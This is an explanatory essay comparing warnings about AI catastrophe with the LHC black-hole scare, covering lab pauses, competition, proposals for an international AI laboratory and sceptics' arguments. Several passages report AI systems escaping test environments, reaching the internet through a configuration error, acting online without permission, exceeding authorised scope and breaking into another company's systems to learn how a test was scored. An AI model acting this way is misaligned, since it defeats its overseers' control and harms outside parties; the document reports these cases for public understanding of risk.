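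There is good evidence that rival AI developers are close in capability. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He has an interest in saying so, but his rivals' frequent releases make the claim plausible.

Establishing whether rivals are less careful is much harder. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Each company can sincerely believe it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. Amodei warned in September against treating the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

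Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further. He argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. Amodei acknowledges that a company can raise standards without being in first place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that, if so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

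### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic wrote the competition argument into its policy in February 2026. The new version dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. One of them, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

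Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on even when all the others stop. But some developers say they would stop in that case. Lawfare quotes one market leader that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If developers mean this, they could stop without any change in what they want, provided they could check on one another and were allowed to agree. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and according to Lawfare, uncertainty about this already discourages them from working together on safety.

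The companies did stop some of their work without such an agreement:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| August to September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour | Several weeks |
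| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Most of these pauses followed alarming behaviour by AI systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI stopped in August because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Anthropic halted some of its training after agents had acted on the internet without permission during tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests.

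OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had also found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

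Anthropic's latest delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is different because he says no incident prompted it. The company decided that its next model needed better alignment and stronger protection against theft, so it put off pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. More than 100 employees are joining dozens who had already moved to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei says the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied by January.

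### Was the pause real, and what did it cost?

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin. It accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a model "for more than a month", and misleading them would carry legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the matter if the company lets them report what they see.

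It is also uncertain how much developers lose competitively by being cautious. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" but hasn't publicly quantified it. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is the clearest sign that caution sets a developer back, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it wants credit for holding back.

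The loss didn't ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in early November. Tech Trenches adds that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the latest delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

These events show that a company can stop some work without losing its competitive position. They are weaker evidence that it could stop all of its work, because every pause was partial or short. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work at around the same time, so each lost less to the other than it would have by stopping alone.

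### How long could one company wait?

If the leading AI company stops alone, it can delay more advanced AI only until a competitor overtakes it. If its lead is three months and it stops for a year, the delay lasts three months, and then a competitor that didn't stop builds the more advanced AI. A company in second place doesn't delay more advanced AI by stopping, unless the leader was hurrying to stay ahead of it.

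On Amodei's figures, one American company could delay progress at the frontier by a few months at most, and all the American companies together could delay it by six to twelve months before a Chinese developer caught up. The joint delay might be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because their progress would slow too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. American companies can't provide that alone if their lead is a year or less, so his plan includes coordination with China and controls on exports to it.

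Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he expects that making the risk very small will take many years, and so will probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the offer is serious. If talks failed, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This plan is more coherent than stopping alone and hoping others follow, but the pause would use up part of the American lead, so negotiators would have only months to reach a deal.

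Lifland also estimates, using his group's model, that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He says the model probably underestimates this effect slightly. Another of Anthropic's measures is a 14-day wait after training each new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, according to Lifland's model. These estimates are very uncertain, but a wait repeated for every new AI model should have more effect than a single delay.

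Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own 14. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. A company that believes 60 days is right but adopts 14 is showing roughly how long it thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes a similar case for common rules, saying they would keep careful developers from losing out to less restrictive ones.

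Only governments could make everyone wait, and in late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel might have helped in 1942, when neither side could warn the other about the risk to the atmosphere. But it doesn't oblige either country to slow down, and a government that receives a warning may suspect a trick.

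### The price of waiting

Waiting can do harm even if no competitor overtakes the company that waits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay would mean that cures come too late for some people who are ill now.

If advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, a delay that postponed all of that benefit by a year would lead to ten million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 10%, a year of safety work would have to remove only a little over a hundredth of it. But if the risk is 0.01%, the figure Dean Ball gave for an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people, even removing it entirely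 would save an expected 820,000 lives, far fewer than the delay would lose.

The benefit of a delay also depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology using bacteria. Today's models show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers need to study. Similarly, the Los Alamos physicists could have used extra time to measure how readily nitrogen fuses.

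Other people worry more about security. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. This is a serious objection if the danger is that a hostile government will use AI to dominate others. It is much weaker if the danger is losing control of AI, which would leave the Chinese government no better off than the American one. Compton feared the end of mankind more than defeat. A policymaker could reasonably fear defeat more if the risk of extinction were tiny and the risk of defeat large, but would need estimates of both.

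Axios also notes that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown might make many people poorer. This helps to explain why governments hesitate, but people can recover from a fall in share prices.

### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and policymakers want to take AI out of the race by setting up an international laboratory modelled on CERN. Chatham House notes that European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do research that none of them could afford alone, that each member state has one vote on its council, and that its intergovernmental status protects it from political pressure. The think tank suggests that a similar AI laboratory could attract researchers who don't want to work for profit, and publish safety tests that companies have little incentive to produce.

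Its supporters disagree about what it should do. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute when Chatham House wrote, saw an international institution as a way to do AI research in a controlled, centralised setting without the profit motive. Other supporters want it to study safety and leave companies to build the models. That would be easier to arrange, but the companies would keep racing each other. The laboratory would also depend on them for access to their best models, and might always lag behind them.

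To recreate the conditions of the LHC, governments would have to move frontier AI development into a joint laboratory and stop companies from doing it elsewhere. CERN did not have to stop companies from building their own LHC, because none were trying to and there was little money to be made from one. Chatham House points out that most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes a joint institution harder to found than it was after the Second World War. A laboratory that included only one of the two countries would be another competitor.

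RHIC's early approval suggests that even a laboratory with no competitors would need someone else to review its decisions. If an AI laboratory's member governments both ran it and judged whether its models were safe, they would have the same conflict of interest as CERN's council.

A more modest version could still help with the competition argument. Chatham House suggests that the laboratory might get access to several companies' models and compare their safety in ways that no single company could. A developer would then have some evidence of whether its rivals were less careful, which it now mostly has to guess.

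## Does the black-hole scare show that alarm about AI is misplaced?

A pause or a joint laboratory is justified only if the danger is real, and sceptics point out that people have panicked over a machine before. In 2008 many people feared that the LHC would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Cartlidge reports that some telephoned CERN in tears and begged the researchers not to switch it on, and Discover reports that others sent physicists death threats. According to Skeptoid, the lawsuit in Hawaii came with statements from the two plaintiffs and five other people. The LHC has since run without destroying the Earth.

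The collider scare supports the sceptics because it had most of what makes the AI warnings persuasive: a technology few people understand, a story in which everyone dies, a few scientists with real credentials who took it seriously, and experts reluctant to call the chance exactly zero. As far as anyone can tell, there was no danger. These features should therefore not persuade anyone by themselves that AI is dangerous. The people who raised the alarm also learned little from being wrong. Walter Wagner went to court in California and New York to stop RHIC, which then ran for eight years without producing a detectable strangelet, and he still sued to stop the LHC.

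Few named writers explicitly compare alarm about AI to the collider scare. The comparison appears mostly in forums and comment threads, where people ask why AI deserves more worry than the collider did. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He puts the collider disasters that the astrophysicist Martin Rees had described in 2003 alongside the fear of AI, and says Rees had tapped "a rich vein of catastrophism". On the other side, the lawyer Eric Johnson, who thought courts should be able to halt the LHC, believed that his way of judging such cases would also suit AI.

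### Counting failed predictions

Other sceptics see alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of false alarms. An article about AI in *Scientific American* cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He also quotes Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964. It also cites warnings from the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people, half the number it supports now.

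Only survivors can count how many predictions of extinction have come true, so the count would be zero however dangerous the past had been. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) offers the reassurance that the Doomsday Clock, which shows how near a group of experts thinks the world is to catastrophe, has not reached midnight since 1947. But after a large enough nuclear war, there might be nobody left to set the clock to midnight.

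The list of failed predictions would also be too short to show that alarm about AI is misplaced, even if survival didn't distort it. If thirty independent predictions all failed, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 10% of such predictions come true. That result is consistent with the risk that Evan Hubinger and others state for AI.

Disasters that people survive are a fairer test, and predictions of those did better. The next European war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though gas killed hardly any soldiers. CSIS counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would "kill tens of millions of people in a short time" as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But that figure is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone. The warning,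 given a few months before the pandemic, was more right than wrong. If catastrophe includes mass death as well as extinction, the historical success rate of such predictions is not zero.

Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, a column by the physicist Tony Rothman, lists the LHC scare among false prophecies such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. But the fault behind that fear was real, and programmers spent years repairing it. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether people prevented a disaster or it was never going to happen.

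The record does show that people warn of the end of the world far more often than it comes close. A warning alone is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a listener has to look at the reasons for it.

The LHC's safe start is weak evidence too. If the chance of disaster had been one in 1,000, the expected deaths would have been nearly seven million, but the collider would still have had a 99.9% chance of running without incident, and people would now be calling the alarm foolish just the same. The physicists' argument from the survival of old, dense stars, published before the first beam, is better grounds for saying they were right. RHIC provides somewhat better evidence than survival alone, because physicists looked for strangelets there and could have found harmless ones.

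### Disasters of unlimited size

Another objection is that people can imagine a disaster from almost any research. A column in Physics World warns about arguments from "unknown unknowns". Anyone who accepts such arguments could demand a ban on mobile phones because they might cause cancer, or on genetically modified crops because they might cause disease. If the imagined harm is large enough, any probability above zero seems to outweigh any benefit, and no experiment could go ahead.

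The philosopher Derek Leben considers this problem for both AI and the LHC in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). Blaise Pascal had argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God. Leben applies the same reasoning to extinction, which he treats as an infinite loss, but counts only risks above some threshold of plausibility. He thinks the fear of AI passes this threshold, but the fear of a black hole at the LHC may not. He also thinks it plausible that humanity could die out because it never built an advanced AI that could have saved it. In his view, the two infinite losses cancel out, which leaves only AI's ordinary benefits, so people should build it.

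The cancellation shows why arguing from the stakes alone fails, because someone can always imagine an equally large disaster on the other side. But it isn't a reason to build AI. Extinction is the same loss however it happens, so what matters is which choice makes it more likely. If building AI carried a 10% risk of extinction and not building it carried a 1% risk, the two would not cancel, and building it would be worse by nine percentage points.

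The objection is therefore a good answer to anyone who would stop a project over a one in a trillion chance, but not to someone who says the chance is 10% and gives evidence. That person may be mistaken, but a sceptic has to show it by addressing the evidence, which the commentary on "extraordinary claims" also called for. Many warnings about AI fall somewhere between these two cases. They start from real incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, but these fall well short of showing that AI could cause extinction, and for the rest of the argument the warnings rely on how large the loss would be.

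### Alarm and the headlines

Sceptics are right that the press did much to spread the collider scare. Frank Wilczek's careful reply in *Scientific American* in 1999 led the *Sunday Times* to print "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth", as Mirsky recalls. In 2012, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC*, publicity for a new book linked the collider to a Mayan doomsday due that December. Later, a passage in another book by Rees revived the story in the British tabloids, and Gizmodo complained that it had become a top result on Google News. None of these revivals followed a discovery in physics.

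Public interest in an AI catastrophe has been just as changeable. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that more than 30,000 people had once signed a letter demanding a pause, but that the public had since moved on. Six months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 25 million views within days. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to the public mood. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT. By the time Coxon wrote, polls had shown that a majority opposed new data centres, so people were readier to listen.

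James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis offers another explanation in the *New York Times* report *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026): "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." He compares AI to air travel, which frightens people more than driving even though flying is safer.

This helps explain when people worry, but not whether they are right to. Between 2023 and early 2026 the public lost interest while the models became far more capable. If attention is a poor guide to danger, we can infer as little about the risk from the quiet period as from the panic.

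The two alarms also reached the public differently. Newspapers made the collider story out of an idea that most specialists had already rejected. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of extinction. Those researchers had believed in this risk for years before it made headlines.

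### What the specialists thought

The black-hole scare differs from alarm about AI mainly in who was afraid. Before the LHC started, almost every specialist denied the danger, and most of the fear came from outside the field. CERN could list endorsements from three professional societies of physicists. It said that the overwhelming majority of physicists expected any microscopic black hole to be unstable, and acknowledged only "a few papers" that suggested otherwise. Some doubters, including Rees, had good credentials, but none of them had helped build the machine.

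Many of the people who build AI systems or did the basic research behind them are warning about the danger. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Hubinger all take it seriously. The December 2024 survey's median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, and no survey of particle physicists about the LHC would have produced a figure anything like that.

In 2018 Pinker could still write that most AI experts weren't seriously worried about it. Much of his evidence is now out of date. He knew of no project to build a general AI, and now several companies say they are building one. He pointed out that no program had moved toward taking over the laboratory, and that engineers test AI before they use it. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. None of this refutes Pinker's main argument, that being intelligent is not the same as wanting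 power. But the agents didn't need to want power to attack. METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how their test was scored.

AI specialists still disagree widely about the risk. A quarter of the respondents to the December 2024 survey put it at 1% or less. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such a danger, and that he would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI doing so. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build a superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 but says that AI poses many real risks (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026).

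These sceptics mostly argue that the danger is distant, or that today's methods won't lead to it. The physicists made the much stronger claim that no collision at the LHC could produce a dangerous black hole, and gave reasons that would hold even if their theories about black holes were wrong. Etzioni could be right about the next ten years, but it would still be unclear what happens in 30. So a developer can't justify the same confidence as the physicists by pointing out that some AI specialists are calm.

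### Reasons to discount the insiders

Sceptics have good replies to the argument from specialist opinion, including that insiders may profit from alarm. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), says the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself" and flatters the companies by implying that only geniuses could make something so dangerous. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) says the chief executives' manifestos contain so much marketing language that it is hard to tell how serious the threat is. Science and Culture Today quotes Marcus as saying that campaigners outside the companies are good at getting publicity and have raised perhaps a billion dollars.

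AI companies also have an incentive to play down danger, since calling their own products dangerous invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. In 2008 the collider insiders were right to deny the danger, even though they had an interest in doing so.

Suppose, for illustration, that you initially give a serious danger from AI a 5% probability. If prominent insiders would be 80% likely to sound the alarm when the danger was real, and 40% likely to do so for their own reasons when it wasn't, their alarm should raise your estimate to about 9.5%. If you distrust them so much that you think they would be equally likely to sound it either way, your estimate should stay at 5%. You could treat their alarm as evidence of safety only if you thought insiders were less likely to warn when the danger was real.

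Ball also questions insiders' expertise. An earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), argues that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in it makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders know very little about the fields they expect disaster to come from, such as biology. This is the better objection. CERN could cite experts on particle collisions, dense stars and risk analysis, whose knowledge together covered the whole argument. Someone who trains neural networks knows a lot about whether a model can be controlled but not much about whether a virus could kill everyone. Marcus makes the same distinction about Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.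 He thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people at those companies believe, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

Talking Points Memo also points out that the researchers have no framework for working out their probabilities. Their estimates are beliefs rather than calculations, and because they work in the same offices, read the same essays and talk to one another, a hundred estimates may contain little more information than a few. But nobody has calculated that the danger is negligible either. The physicists' near-unanimity deserved trust because they had a published argument to agree on, whereas on AI both the alarmed and the calm are mostly reporting their judgment.

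### How to answer people who are afraid

CERN answered the fears about the LHC in two very different ways. One was to do the work. John Ellis told a conference in 2010 that colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to calculate what tiny black holes would do, Physics World reports. CERN published a summary in nine other languages and dealt with particular fears one at a time, even odd ones:

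- Some people worried that the beam would start runaway fusion in the block of carbon that absorbs it. CERN explained that fusion can keep going only in material that something is compressing, and the beam hits the block once, from one side.
- Others feared the same in a tank of nitrogen in the tunnel. CERN replied that there was no such tank, and that its argument about the block would apply to one anyway.
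- A further fear was that the beam might set off an explosion in the liquid helium that cools the magnets. Two physicists studied this separately and found that it could not start fusion there.

The other way was to ridicule the worry. CERN's page also prints a remark by the Nobel laureate Vitaly Ginzburg that the idea of dangerous black holes "is rubbish" and that unqualified people had spread it for publicity. The physicist Brian Cox went further and used an obscenity for anyone who believed it. *Anyone who thinks the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world*, a blog post that takes its title from his remark, urges the LHC's supporters to "stop listening to the bullies" and consider whether they should oppose it. Ginzburg and Cox were right about the physics, but an insult gives doubters no argument to check, and someone who was wrong could have used the same insult.

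Nobody seems to have measured which approach calmed more people. The death threats were still arriving in the week before the LHC started, after CERN had published its review. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* recommends the white dwarf argument for people who ask in good faith, because it needs no "arrogant presumption that we understand physics at high energies". For someone who then says that you can never be perfectly sure, it recommends an analogy instead of more physics. Even if a published argument doesn't persuade the most frightened people, everyone else can use it to decide whom to believe.

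Much of what the public hears about AI resembles Ginzburg's remark more than CERN's calculations. President Trump calls an AI apocalypse a "hoax", which Salon's writer thinks most people find unsettling. Alarm has the same fault when it comes without an argument. Ball reports that when Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC, the presenter had a number but no argument to question him about, and could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

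An AI developer can't yet answer "could AI kill us all?" the way CERN answered the question about black holes. It can answer narrower questions that way, such as whether the model it sells could copy itself to a computer outside the company. To do so, it would have to publish what its testers tried, what the model did, and what would have counted as a failure. It should also say which questions it can't answer.
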